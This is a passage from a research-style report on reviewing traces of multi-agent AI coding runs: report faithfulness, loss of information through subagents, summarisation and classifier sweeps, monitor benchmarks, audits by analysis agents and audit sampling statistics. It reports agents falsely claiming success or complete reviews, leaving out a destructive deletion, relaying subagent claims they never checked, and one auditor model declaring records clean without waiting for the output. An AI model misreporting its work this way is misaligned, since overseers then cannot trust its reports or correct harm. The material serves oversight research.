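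Across all reports, the model classified 35.3 percent of claims as unsupported. The researchers treat that figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The omission rate is less vulnerable, because a lenient model would understate it by counting some omitted actions as covered.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) offers a likely reason for the leniency. It compares agents' claims of success with the recorded state of the systems they were supposed to change. Model judges took confident closing language, and sometimes a long series of actions, as evidence that the agent had finished. On one set of tasks in personal apps, 76 percent of failures by agents that explicitly signalled completion were false claims of success. A judge that relies on confident language will therefore tend to miss these failures.

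Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat by hand. One researcher compared each report with the records that preceded it, and another verified the result. 162 reports (37 percent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 of those contained three or more.

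They also studied 339 claims that agents made, then admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. In 69 percent of these, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done," but it had pushed to a branch that the user's pull request didn't track, so the pull request still lacked the changes. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version.

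A reviewer who searched the log would quickly see that a test run was missing. These cases are harder because the log does contain a push, passing tests and a successful health check, so the reviewer also has to work out which branch the agent pushed to and which version it checked.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Inaccurate reporting by the agent, mostly premature claims of success or completion, featured in 22.6 percent of these episodes. This figure is a share of developers' complaints, not of all agent reports.

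Inaccurate reporting also made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But episodes per developer message fell over the same period, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more frequent.

The study by Tang and colleagues counts only problems that developers noticed and mentioned to the agent. A developer who doesn't know that an agent deleted a folder can't complain that the report left it out, so the study's figures are least informative about the omissions that matter most in a later review. The studies also overlap. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the 20,574 sessions, and Yang and colleagues drew the admitted errors they studied from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had found.

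Newer models may report more accurately. Anthropic found in its own assessment that Mythos 5.1, its September 2026 model, was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But a report with no false claims can still leave out the deletion.

### Omissions a reader would act on

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that every summary leaves things out, and point out that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. Readers don't need to know that the agent in the invented example opened the settings or had to run its script twice, so leaving those details out is harmless compression.

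Leaving out call 4, which deleted the archives, is different because a reader who knew about it would try to restore them. The omission rate counts all ten calls equally, so it would still have been 0.7 if the agent had reported the deletion instead of the row count. The study therefore measures compression well, but only partly measures how often agents leave out something the reader would have acted on.

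A possible starting point in its data is the set of calls that matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, overwriting a project's shared history, or discarding unsaved changes. There were 1,148 of these among the 355,942 calls (0.3 percent), or about one for every five sessions. The researchers do not give a separate omission rate for them, although a reviewer would probably learn more from that than from the overall rate of 0.906.

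Software could also list these commands directly from the log, whether or not the report mentions them. At the same rate of 0.3 percent, the 6,240-call run in the earlier example would contain about 20 of them, which a person could look at in ten minutes. A pattern for shell commands would miss a deletion inside a script or an email to the wrong customer, and it would also match many harmless deletions of temporary files.

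*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reader can learn from agents' reports. A language model extracted facts, such as failures, decisions and remaining risks, from the records of 37 coding tasks and turned them into 4,799 questions. A model then scored 52.0 percent when it answered the questions from the agent's reports and 92.7 percent when it answered them from the full record.

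Reports do much better here than an omission rate of 0.906 would suggest, because one sentence can convey facts about many calls. The agents also had more opportunity to report than usual, since they reported at four stages and the user explicitly asked about remaining risks at the last one.

The reports left out information that mattered to a supervisor. Two models independently judged a sample of questions for relevance to a supervisor. On the 125 that both considered relevant, the scores were 55 percent with the reports and 91 percent with the full record. That gap of 36 points should have nearly disappeared if the reports had left out only trivia, but it was close to the 41-point gap for all questions.

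One missing fact concerned Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent had found that, under certain settings, a user who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of being logged out normally. The agent did not explain this in its progress reports. A supervisor who knew about the error might well have asked for another fix before accepting the work.

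This is better evidence that reports leave out useful information than the omission rate is. But models wrote the questions, answered them, did most of the grading and judged which questions were relevant, so a human supervisor might not care about some of the facts they selected.

In the same study, two human annotators examined a sample of the facts that readers could not recover, and attributed more than half of the gap to facts the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding only a brief mention to a report made no detectable difference to the score. An action can therefore count as covered in the omission rate even when the report gives too little detail for a reader to judge it.

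When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, scores rose by about eight points, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the missing detail. The agents could also provide far more information than they reported. When asked the questions directly, they answered 93.6 percent correctly. But a supervisor would have to know what to ask, and Xu and colleagues questioned the agents while the whole session was still in the agents' context. Someone reviewing a run weeks later may have only the stored files.

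An agent's report can also fail to mention something the agent did not do. The omission rate cannot detect this, because it counts only actions in the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents built on twelve models. The researchers asked the agents to review collections of files and explain how much they had covered. Every collection was small enough to fit in the model's working context. The researchers then used the tool calls to work out which files the agent had seen any part of.

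In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The agent admitted the gap in its report in only a fifth of these incomplete reviews. It falsely claimed a complete review in 53 percent of them and did not mention the gap in the remaining 28 percent. A language model classified the reports, but its task was easier than the one that failed with SWE-chat, because it received a computed list of the unread files.

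Here a reader would clearly have acted on the missing information, by sending the agent back or reading the files themselves. The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 percent, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

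Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their percentages don't apply to ordinary work. But the tasks were feasible, and the agents were not told to hide anything.

### When one agent reports to another

In a nested run, a subagent's report usually goes first to the parent agent, which doesn't see the subagent's tool calls and treats the report as evidence of what happened. A fact about the subagent's work therefore reaches the user only if both the subagent's report and the parent's include it.

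Some arithmetic illustrates how quickly this could thin out the record. Suppose every report mentions 9.4 percent of the actions available to it, and that whether one report includes an action has no bearing on whether the next one does. An action by a subagent one level down would then reach the user with a probability of 0.094 × 0.094 = 0.0088, which is under 1 percent. For the example run with 156 agents, the same rule gives:

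| Agent's position | Tool calls | Share that would reach the user | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 40 | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| One level down | 200 | 0.88% | 1.8 |
| Two levels down | 1,000 | 0.083% | 0.8 |
| Three levels down | 5,000 | 0.0078% | 0.4 |

The user would hear about roughly seven of the 6,240 calls. Probably none of those seven would be among the 5,000 at the lowest level, where a-093 deleted the archives.

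This is an illustration, not an estimate. The 9.4 percent describes how agents condense long logs, whereas a parent condenses messages that are already short and may keep much more of them. A sensible parent would also be more likely to pass on "I deleted the archives" than "I opened the settings". The losses also need not be independent. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), which models how information passes through layers of agents, cautions that real summarisers drop related items together. A parent that considers disk space minor might leave out the whole subject, including the deletion.

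Direct measurements are scarce. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found that a strong model named a warning sign in all 180 of its direct readings, but weaker subagents included it in only 96 of 180 summaries. That is a serious loss in one step, though far smaller than the illustration assumes for an average tool call.

Models do not always lose information when they pass it on, however. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), models passed a set of facts along a chain, with explicit instructions to preserve them. The weaker model lost information along the way, but the stronger one did not show this decline. Subagents, though, are normally asked to condense information rather than preserve all of it. Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When the researchers introduced an error into a chain of the weaker model, it survived in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending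 on the message format.

Asking subagents to disclose more may help only a little. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined agents that send subagents to search for information. If a subagent failed to retrieve a source, the main agent would not know unless the subagent reported it. Instructions to report such failures brought limited gains, partly because the main agent also has to use the reports properly.

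Information can also be lost when a main agent instructs a subagent. In 29 of 292 software builds examined in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) (9.9 percent), the main agent knew a required detail but included it in none of its instructions to the coding subagent. This count is a lower bound, because it excludes details that the main agent passed on only after the subagent had written the code. In the invented example of the database move, the finance department's condition was lost in the same way.

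Using subagents can make a review more thorough without making the final report more likely to disclose what was missed. Smyth and colleagues ran a further 1,200 reviews in which they either required six models to use subagents or prohibited them from doing so. The models were more likely to open every file when they had to delegate. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the final report failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher with subagents than without. The researchers also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

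None of these experiments measures what share of a subagent's actions appears in the report to the user. Yang and colleagues list reporting between agents as a question for future work.

Nesting also makes a false claim harder to check. Suppose a subagent reports "All tests pass" without running any, and its parent repeats this to the user. A reviewer who compares the parent's report with the parent's transcript will find the subagent's message, which seems to confirm the claim. To discover that nobody ran the tests, the reviewer has to look for the test run in the subagent's transcript.

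## Using other AI models to summarise and search traces

A reviewer may have to open dozens of transcripts to discover that a subagent never ran the tests. Reviewers can delegate this reading to analysis agents, which are AI agents that read, search or summarise other agents' traces. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had analysis agents audit records of simulated office work. An audit took seven to eleven minutes on average, depending on the agent's tools.

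Those records were far shorter than the trace of the example run with 156 agents. Its 4.68 million words are roughly six million tokens, the word fragments that models process, which is more than most models can take in at once. Reviewers therefore have to shorten the trace, search it piece by piece, or work back from a known failure to its cause.

### Layered summaries

The shortening can happen in layers:

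1. Software cuts the trace into pieces that a model can read whole, such as single transcripts.
2. A model summarises each piece, with the same instructions every time.
3. A model summarises groups of those summaries, and repeats this until one page is left.
4. A person reads the page and follows links down to the original entries wherever something looks odd.

Summarising each transcript from the example run in 200 words would produce 31,200 words, or about two hours' reading. Combining these summaries ten at a time would leave 16, which a person could read in 13 minutes. A final 400-word page would then cover 6,240 tool calls, at about one word for every 16 calls.

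*Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a method in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. The method is suited to finding misuse that shows only as a pattern across many interactions, because each higher-level summary covers many of them.

Layered summaries are less suited to finding a contradiction between two details. In the database move, the finance department's condition and the deletion are in different transcripts. The summariser that combines their branches can detect the conflict only if both facts have survived to that point. If each fact must first pass through two summaries, and each summary independently keeps it 70 percent of the time, the probability that both survive is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. The probability may be lower if the deletion looks like routine tidying.

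Summaries can drop qualifications very early in a workflow. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulated workflows, a finance manager personally leaned towards an 18 percent discount that the pricing committee had not approved. The first summary omitted the manager's hedge in 137 of the 146 runs where the researchers could assess it. In 38 of 150 runs, the customer eventually received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

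The problem got worse when agents merged records. In 50 runs, an agent had to combine two records that disagreed about the discount. It chose the more definite version in 41 runs and the less definite one in nine, and it never flagged the contradiction. These agents were writing business documents rather than reviews, but an analysis agent faces the same choice when two transcripts disagree. Its instructions should probably require it to report disagreements without resolving them.

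*TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered system for diagnosing failed runs. A program first arranges each trace in rows, with the agent's reasoning, its action and the result side by side. One agent then shortens only the cells that exceed a set length. A second lists the errors in each trace and their likely causes. A third counts error types across all the traces and writes a report, with the traces it mentions in an appendix. The counting step gives each trace a single error label, so the totals can omit secondary errors that appear in a trace's diagnosis.

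The researchers tested TraceSIR on 150 failed runs and compared its reports with Claude Code's reports on the same traces. Six experts, who didn't know which system had written which report, preferred TraceSIR in all six comparisons that used the same underlying model. They gave its reports between 53 and 89 points out of 100.

Language models also graded the reports, and they gave higher scores than the experts every time. Averaged over all 12 combinations of system, model and type of task, the models gave 85 points and the experts 66. In one case, the models gave 81 points to a report that the experts had rated at 40. The scores reflect how well supported and useful a report is, but they don't measure recall, and a report can be well supported and useful while missing half the errors. Every run in the test had also failed, so each contained something to find.

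### Classifier sweeps

An alternative to summarising is a classifier sweep, in which a model goes through every part of a set of transcripts and flags a specified kind of behaviour. The reviewer first defines the behaviour, such as deleting data that the agent did not create, and adds some borderline examples. Software splits the transcripts into overlapping pieces. The model decides whether each piece contains the behaviour and quotes the lines that support every positive answer. A person reads the flagged passages, tightens the definition and runs the sweep again.

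Docent, a tool from the research laboratory Transluce, lets users search collections of agent transcripts for behaviour they describe in ordinary language. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Scout runs transcripts through "scanners" that can use either a language model or a simple text pattern.

Searching for a text pattern takes almost no compute, so it is worth checking what a language model adds. Ma and colleagues compared the two in a workflow where an assistant passed restricted company information to employees who had no right to see it. A language model found such leaks in 70 of 90 runs. A search for unique marker strings that the researchers had planted in the restricted fields found only 32 of the 70 leaks, because agents usually paraphrased. A search for a list of typical phrases found 64.

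The phrase list's performance was uneven, though. It found leaked forecast figures in three runs, whereas the model found them in 18, often in wordings that weren't on the list, such as "18% unfavorable variance". The researchers measured the list against the model's results, so the comparison can't show how many leaks the model missed.

Sweeps also raise false alarms, which can outnumber the real cases when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of the 6,240 calls in the example run are harmful, and a sweep catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It would flag nine harmful calls and about 311 harmless ones, so fewer than 3 percent of its flags would be correct. The sweep would still be worth running, because at 30 seconds per call a person could check all 320 flags in 2 hours 40 minutes, while the whole trace would take 52 hours. But that person would have to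 stay alert through long stretches of false alarms, which the experiments on human reviewers suggest is hard.

A sweep can't find behaviour that nobody thought to name. It can also miss a named behaviour when the context that makes it wrong is in another piece, as with a-093's deletion of the archives. Adding the original request to every piece would help in this case, though there would be more text to process each time. It would not help when the missing context is a message between two other subagents.

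### Locating the cause of a known failure

Once people know that a run has failed, they can give a model the trace and the failure, and ask which agent was responsible and at which step the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) set an early baseline for this, using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method for identifying the agent was right just over half the time, and the best for identifying the step was right about one time in seven. The models tested are now well out of date, but the gap between the two tasks matters because reviewers who know the agent might still have 40 calls to examine.

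The survey by Wang and colleagues describes later methods, several of which narrow the search before giving an answer. RAFFLES repeatedly proposes an explanation, has an evaluator criticise it, and revises it. VerifyMAS checks each item on a list of possible error types against the whole trace, and looks for the responsible agent only when the evidence supports one of those errors. The list makes the search more manageable, but the method may miss errors that aren't on it.

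Other methods train a specialised model. To get training examples in which the error's location is already known, AgenTracer replays runs with altered steps and Aegis injects faults into runs. StepFinder gives each step an error score based on how it fits into the sequence. FAMAS instead compares repeated runs of the same task and flags actions that appear in most of the failed runs and few of the successful ones. Someone investigating an overnight run that happened only once has no repeated runs to compare.

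DoVer tests a suspected cause by changing the message or plan in question, rerunning everything after that point, and checking whether the outcome changes. In the database move, investigators could put the finance department's condition back into the main agent's instruction to a-004, the agent preparing the server. If a-093 then left the archives alone, they would have good evidence that the missing condition mattered. They would need several reruns, because agents can behave differently from one run to the next. They would also need a working copy of the old system with the archives still in it.

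A successful rerun doesn't necessarily identify a single cause. Investigators could also have prevented the deletion by changing the message in which a-018 told a-093 that anything from before this year could be deleted. Both changes would pass DoVer's test. A benchmark that accepts only one decisive step needs a rule for choosing between the two, such as taking the earlier one, and that rule may not match how a company assigns responsibility.

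### What monitors notice in real sessions

Locating a cause is easier than noticing that something needs attention. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested "monitors", which are language models that look for decisions the user should check. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three tests with 100 examples each.

For SpecGAP, the researchers deleted four or five requirements from the description of a software project and left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find the behaviour that the description no longer covers. For SilentSwap, they left the description unchanged and made five changes to the code that contradict it. They kept a change only if all the project's existing tests still passed and a new test written for that change failed. They also ran each new test with and without the other four changes, to make sure that only its own change affected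 the result.

FeedbackTrace comes closest to reviewing a trace. It uses real coding sessions from SWE-chat in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, and cuts off each record just before the objection. The monitor has to name the decision the agent should have checked with the user and cite one or two steps as evidence. In one example, an agent's cleanup at the end of a session risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

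| Test | Main measures, all from 0 to 1 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | F1 score for matching the deleted requirements | 0.558 |
| SilentSwap | Overlap with the changed lines of code | 0.708 |
| | Correct description of the changes | 0.730 |
| FeedbackTrace | Match with the decision the user objected to | 0.518 |
| | At least one correct step cited | 0.610 |

For its decision score, FeedbackTrace gives a monitor 1 if its answer could replace the reference answer, 0.5 if the decision is right but incompletely described, and 0 otherwise. It also scores the quality of the monitor's questions and evidence. Where a score depends on meaning, FeedbackTrace uses the average from two language model judges.

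A score of 0.518 therefore doesn't mean that the monitor found 52 percent of the decisions. The researchers also counted failures for three monitors. If those counts include incomplete answers, as they appear to, the top scorer, GLM-5.3, was fully right in 45 of 100 sessions according to one judge and 34 according to the other.

The test favoured the monitors because every session contained exactly one such decision, and they had that information. They also had to process only about 54,000 tokens on average, less than a hundredth of the example run. However, all eight monitors ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so the results don't show the limit of what current models can do. The same models might do noticeably better with more reasoning.

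In every failed FeedbackTrace case that the researchers audited, the monitor had the relevant steps in its context. Better retrieval alone would not have fixed those failures, although presenting the steps more clearly might have helped.

To address this, the researchers organise the record before the monitor reads it. Ordinary software, without a language model, gives an identifier to each paragraph the agent wrote and to each tool call with its result. It groups these items into behaviours, each made up of the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply. It then groups the behaviours by task and links related tasks. The monitor reads the record by task, with the latest task marked as current, and can trace every item back to its place in the original.

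This "evidence graph" raised the decision score in FeedbackTrace for seven of the eight monitors, from an average of 0.42 to 0.47. It also helped all eight cite at least one correct step in more sessions, raising the average share from 51 to 56 percent. Monitors still had trouble with long sessions. Using the ordinary record, three monitors studied more closely cited at least one correct step in 67 percent of the shortest third of sessions, but in only 42 percent of the longest third. With the graph, they did so in 53 percent of the longest third.

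In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues did not guarantee that there was something to find. They gave three monitors 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the ordinary record, flagged 45 of the sessions with such a decision and 44 of those without, so its flags barely distinguished the two groups. GLM-5.3 did best. With the graph, it flagged 27 of the sessions with such a decision and eight of those without.

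If one session in 20 contained such a decision, GLM-5.3's rates would produce about 179 flags in 1,000 sessions. Of these, 27 would be correct, and the monitor would miss another 23 decisions. The flags could still help someone decide where to look first, but they would be a poor reason to leave the other 821 sessions unread.

FeedbackTrace also takes its reference answers from users' objections, so it can't test whether monitors notice decisions that the user never found out about. Those may be the decisions that a later reviewer most needs to find.

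Sun and colleagues also built the evidence graph into a set of review instructions for the coding agent Codex and tried it on five known problems. In one, the agent tested a connection to an outside service and reported that the test had passed, but the test had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. With the review instructions, the agent noticed this and told the user that the connection remained unverified. The researchers chose the five problems in advance and ran each only once with the instructions and once without, so the results provide little evidence of how often the method works.

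### Audits of multi-agent traces

Ma and colleagues built workflows containing failures that arise between agents. In one, several customer-service agents each pay a customer an amount within their own limit, but the total exceeds their shared cap. A reviewer who looks at only one agent sees nothing wrong.

The analysis agent receives the trace along with the company's rules and permissions. It links the agents, tools and documents in a graph, follows the messages between them, and looks for the point where an organisational rule first fails. For every finding, it must identify that point, trace the path from the first anomaly to the harm, and cite the relevant steps with exact quotations. A program then checks that each citation matches the record. Whether the cited steps prove the finding must be judged separately.

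The researchers tested several models as auditors on 100 records from these workflows. The failure that the workflow was designed to provoke had occurred in 44 of the records.

| Auditor | Known failures flagged, out of 44 | Findings | Findings with citations that resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 81 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 85 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 73 | 70 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 18 | 28 | 21 |
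| GPT-5.6 Sol, free-text report | 43 | 87 | 42 |

(The free-text auditor reported a problem in all 44 records, but the software that extracted its findings recognised only 43.)

The strict format had little effect on how many failures GPT-5.6 Sol flagged, but it made the findings much easier to verify. The free-text reports contained many quotations, but 55 of the 100 omitted step identifiers, so a reader would have to search the record to find the quoted passages.

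GPT-5.6 Sol's result of 44 out of 44 calls for some caution, because the same model had judged some of the workflows and so helped decide which runs counted as failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro's identical result is more reassuring. The workflows were also short and well documented, and the failures were of five kinds that the researchers had designed to be observable.

Grok's result shows that an audit can look complete when the auditor has hardly read anything. Of its 100 reports, 97 had the correct format, but its transcripts show it starting commands to inspect the records, waiting less than a second, and declaring the records clean before the output arrived. Someone who saw only the reports could not have told these verdicts from careful ones.

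GPT-5.6 Sol also reported findings on 33 of the 56 records where the intended failure had not occurred. Many of these findings probably identified real errors, though not the ones the workflows were meant to test. In one record, an assistant told an employee that a human-resources agent had confirmed a colleague's move to another team, when the agent had only asked a follow-up question. A review by another model rated all the findings on these records as supported.

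Ma and colleagues then ran the same auditor on 100 traces from outside their own workflows, taken from the dataset released with *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They selected traces from seven frameworks without looking at the labels. The auditor filed 29 findings, each on a different trace. All 95 pieces of evidence it cited matched a step and an exact quotation in the record. Agents commonly presented the previous agent's uncertainty or failed check as an established fact or a completed step.

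The other 71 traces may also contain problems. The researchers never compared the results with the existing labels, so nobody knows how many problems the auditor missed. The auditor was looking for failures in the interaction between agents, so a mistake that one agent made alone might not count. It was also told not to assume rules or permissions that weren't in the log, so it was unlikely to find a breach of an unrecorded rule. Half the traces had 15 steps or fewer, and longer runs might be even harder to audit.

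### Checks on an analysis agent

A reviewer who wants to rely on an analysis agent has to test it on traces like the ones under review. The reviewer can start by requiring a source step for every claim. A program can check for almost no money that the steps exist and the quotations match, but a person still has to decide whether they support the claim. Reading the 95 pieces of evidence from the outside traces at two minutes each would take a little over three hours. For a large set of findings, the reviewer might read only a sample of the cited passages in their original context.

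The trace steps that an analysis agent cites can't show what the agent left out. They can also make a false claim look well supported. For example, an analysis agent that repeats "deployed and healthy" can cite a health check that did succeed, and the quotation will match the trace even if the check tested the old version.

To find out what the analysis agent misses, reviewers can plant known errors and count how many it finds. This measures recall but takes a good deal of preparation. If someone inserts a folder deletion into a copy of a trace, later entries may still show the folder in place, and the agent could detect that inconsistency instead of the error. Staging small runs in which agents really make the mistake, as Ma and colleagues did, is more realistic but takes longer. With either method, reviewers must keep the planted material out of the original log, which people may need as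 evidence.

Testing the agent on planted errors only measures how well it finds errors of that kind. Kimi K2.6 found 41 of the 44 known failures, but all three it missed were among the ten in which information changed as it passed between agents. An overall recall figure would have hidden this weakness. Even if the model had found all 44, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall would run from 92 to 100 percent, and it would apply only to failures like those in the test.

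Comparing two independent models requires at least twice as much reading, plus human time for every disagreement. On the 100 workflow records, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 93 cases on whether there was a problem. Grok agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol in only 49. That low agreement would have alerted a reviewer to Grok's skipped inspections even if the reviewer hadn't read its transcripts.

Agreement is less informative because models can share blind spots. Let each of two models miss a share *m* of the errors, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

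*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If each model misses 20 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), only 4 percent of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 percent do. With a correlation of 1, both models miss the same 20 percent, so the second adds nothing. Reviewers can estimate the correlation by giving both models the same planted errors, but the estimate only applies to the kinds of errors they planted.

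Two models from different companies may still share errors, for example if both are as lenient as the model that judged agents' claims in SWE-chat. If both work from the same layered summary, both will also miss anything it left out, so at least one should read the original transcripts.

Judges can disagree about the analysis as well. In FeedbackTrace, one of the two judges, GLM-5.2, ranked its successor GLM-5.3 first with a score of 0.570. The other judge, Qwen3.7-Max, scored GLM-5.3's same answers at 0.465 and put GPT-5.6 Terra slightly ahead. GLM-5.2 scored every monitor higher than Qwen3.7-Max did, so the gap doesn't establish favouritism, but it does show how much a single judge can affect the result.

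People should therefore also read some passages that no model flagged. This can reveal a kind of error that nobody named or planted and that every model missed. It is slow, because a transcript can look harmless on its own, so a reader may need the whole path from a bottom-level agent up to the main agent. Reading one such path takes at least 80 minutes in the example run. A tired or hurried reader can still miss the error, and if harmful paths are rare, a person will probably not have time to read enough paths to find one.

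## How to sample a trace for audit and what a sample can show

A reviewer who has time to read only a small part of a trace can still learn something about the rest by choosing that part at random. Financial auditors have worked this way for decades. According to *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the PCAOB, which regulates audits of US public companies, auditors must either accept some uncertainty or examine all the data, and the cost of examining everything is seldom justified. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of an international standard, defines audit sampling as checking fewer than all the items, with every item having a chance of selection, to draw conclusions about the whole.

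A reviewer may want to know how common a problem is, or whether a rare harmful act, such as the deletion of the archives, happened at all. A sample can give a good estimate of how common a problem is and still be almost useless for finding a rare act.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of the tool calls in a run are bad. One random call is fine with probability 1 − p, and n random calls are all fine with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad call is therefore

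1 − (1 − p)^n.

(This treats the draws as independent. A reviewer who never draws the same call twice does very slightly better.)

Reviewers usually have to reason in the other direction. They have read n calls, found nothing wrong, and want to know how common bad calls could still be. By convention, they rule out any share that would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. The limit is the p for which

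(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact formula requires 59 clean calls to support the claim that p is under 5 percent at 95 percent confidence, and 299 to support the claim that it is under 1 percent.

Doctors have the same problem with complications they haven't seen yet. In a case Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed in 1983, none of 167 patients had a particular reaction, but the true rate could still have been as high as 3/167, or 1.8 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality for their operations.

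The upper limit is not an estimate of the rate, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such limits out of caution can cause errors in later calculations. A company that found no bad calls among 299 and then planned for a rate of 1 percent would expect 62 bad calls in a run of 6,240, even though the run could contain none.

Auditors use much the same arithmetic when they test whether staff follow a required procedure, such as getting approval for payments. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 60 items and can tolerate a lapse rate of 5 percent. The auditor may accept the result if there are no lapses, but may conclude from two or more that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5 percent is too high. One lapse raises the upper limit on the true rate to nearly 8 percent.

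For the example run of 6,240 calls, a random sample of 300 would take two and a half hours to read at 30 seconds a call. It would have these chances of including at least one bad call:

| Bad calls in the run | Share of all calls | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 312 | 5% | Over 99.9999% |
| 62 | 1% | 95% |
| 40 | 0.6% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 39% |
| 1 | 0.016% | 4.8% |

The sample is almost certain to include a fault that affects one call in 20, but it will probably miss a single deletion. To have a 95 percent chance of including the only bad call in a trace, the reviewer would have to read 95 percent of the trace, which would take 49 of the 52 hours.

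As a run grows, a sample of fixed size remains good at measuring how common a problem is but becomes less likely to show whether it happened at all. IAASA lists the number of items in a large population as having a "negligible effect" on sample size, and 299 clean calls support a bad-call rate of "under 1 percent" whether the run has 6,240 calls or 31,240. But 1 percent of the larger run is 312 bad calls instead of 62. If a run contains only one bad call, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes it falls from 4.8 percent in the smaller run to 1 percent in the larger one.

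Auditors can accept missing approvals at rates of 5 or 10 percent partly because they often do no harm, since the payment itself may have been proper. Few companies would accept the same rate for deleted records.

Sampling is much more likely to turn up an error that recurs every night. If each of 60 nightly runs contains one bad call and a reviewer reads 300 random calls from each run, they have a 95 percent chance of coming across at least one bad call. The reading takes 150 hours over two months and may still miss 59 of the bad calls, but the company would learn that it has a recurring problem.

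### Errors in reading and in the log

These probabilities assume that the reader recognises every bad call in the sample. PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise an error. It counts this under nonsampling risk, which a larger sample doesn't remove. If the reader recognises a bad call with probability r, the chance of finding at least one becomes

1 − (1 − rp)^n.

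If the reviewer catches half of the bad calls (r = 0.5), they need 119 apparently clean calls instead of 59 to support "under 5 percent", and 598 instead of 299 to support "under 1 percent". That rate is optimistic compared with the programming study, where participants resolved 39 percent of silent defects.

Readers may also disagree about what counts as bad. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of labelled records of agents at work, pairs of human readers agreed in 118 of 140 cases on whether a record was anomalous. IAASA requires auditors to clearly understand what counts as an error when they design the sample. For a trace, that might mean deciding beforehand whether deleting a temporary file without permission counts as an error.

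A sample of logged calls can't reveal an action that the logger missed. Similarly, the PCAOB says that an auditor who samples recorded sales will never find the unrecorded ones, and should start from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents. A reviewer of a trace could start from the files that changed on disk, or from requests recorded at the network gateway, and check whether each has an entry in the log. The rule of three applies to these tests too, so a completeness test on 100 messages, like the one after the Hugging Face attack, can at best support the claim that fewer than 3 percent are missing.

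Sometimes the log lists an agent whose transcript is missing, perhaps because the software deleted it after 30 days. Under IAASA's rules for lost documents, an auditor can't draw a replacement, and the missing item counts as an error unless the auditor can check it in some other suitable way. If replacements were allowed, a company could improve its results by losing its worst records.

### Single calls or whole transcripts

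The reviewer also has to decide whether to sample individual calls or whole transcripts. Suppose one subagent in the example run misunderstood its job and all 40 of its calls are bad. As the table shows, a random sample of 300 calls would include at least one of them about 86 percent of the time. A random sample of 20 whole transcripts would include that subagent only 13 percent of the time (20 in 156), even though it contains 800 calls and takes more than twice as long to read.

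If the 40 bad calls came from 40 different agents, a sample of 20 transcripts would include at least one bad call 99.8 percent of the time. Sampling whole transcripts is therefore reasonable when the bad calls are spread across many agents, but a poor choice when one agent made them all.

Calls in the same transcript tend to resemble each other, because the agent works from the same instructions and often the same misunderstanding throughout. IAASA advises against drawing blocks of neighbouring items for this reason. A reviewer can draw 20 whole transcripts at random, but has to count them as 20 items rather than 800 calls. If all 20 are clean, the reviewer can conclude only that fewer than 21 of the 156 agents went wrong.

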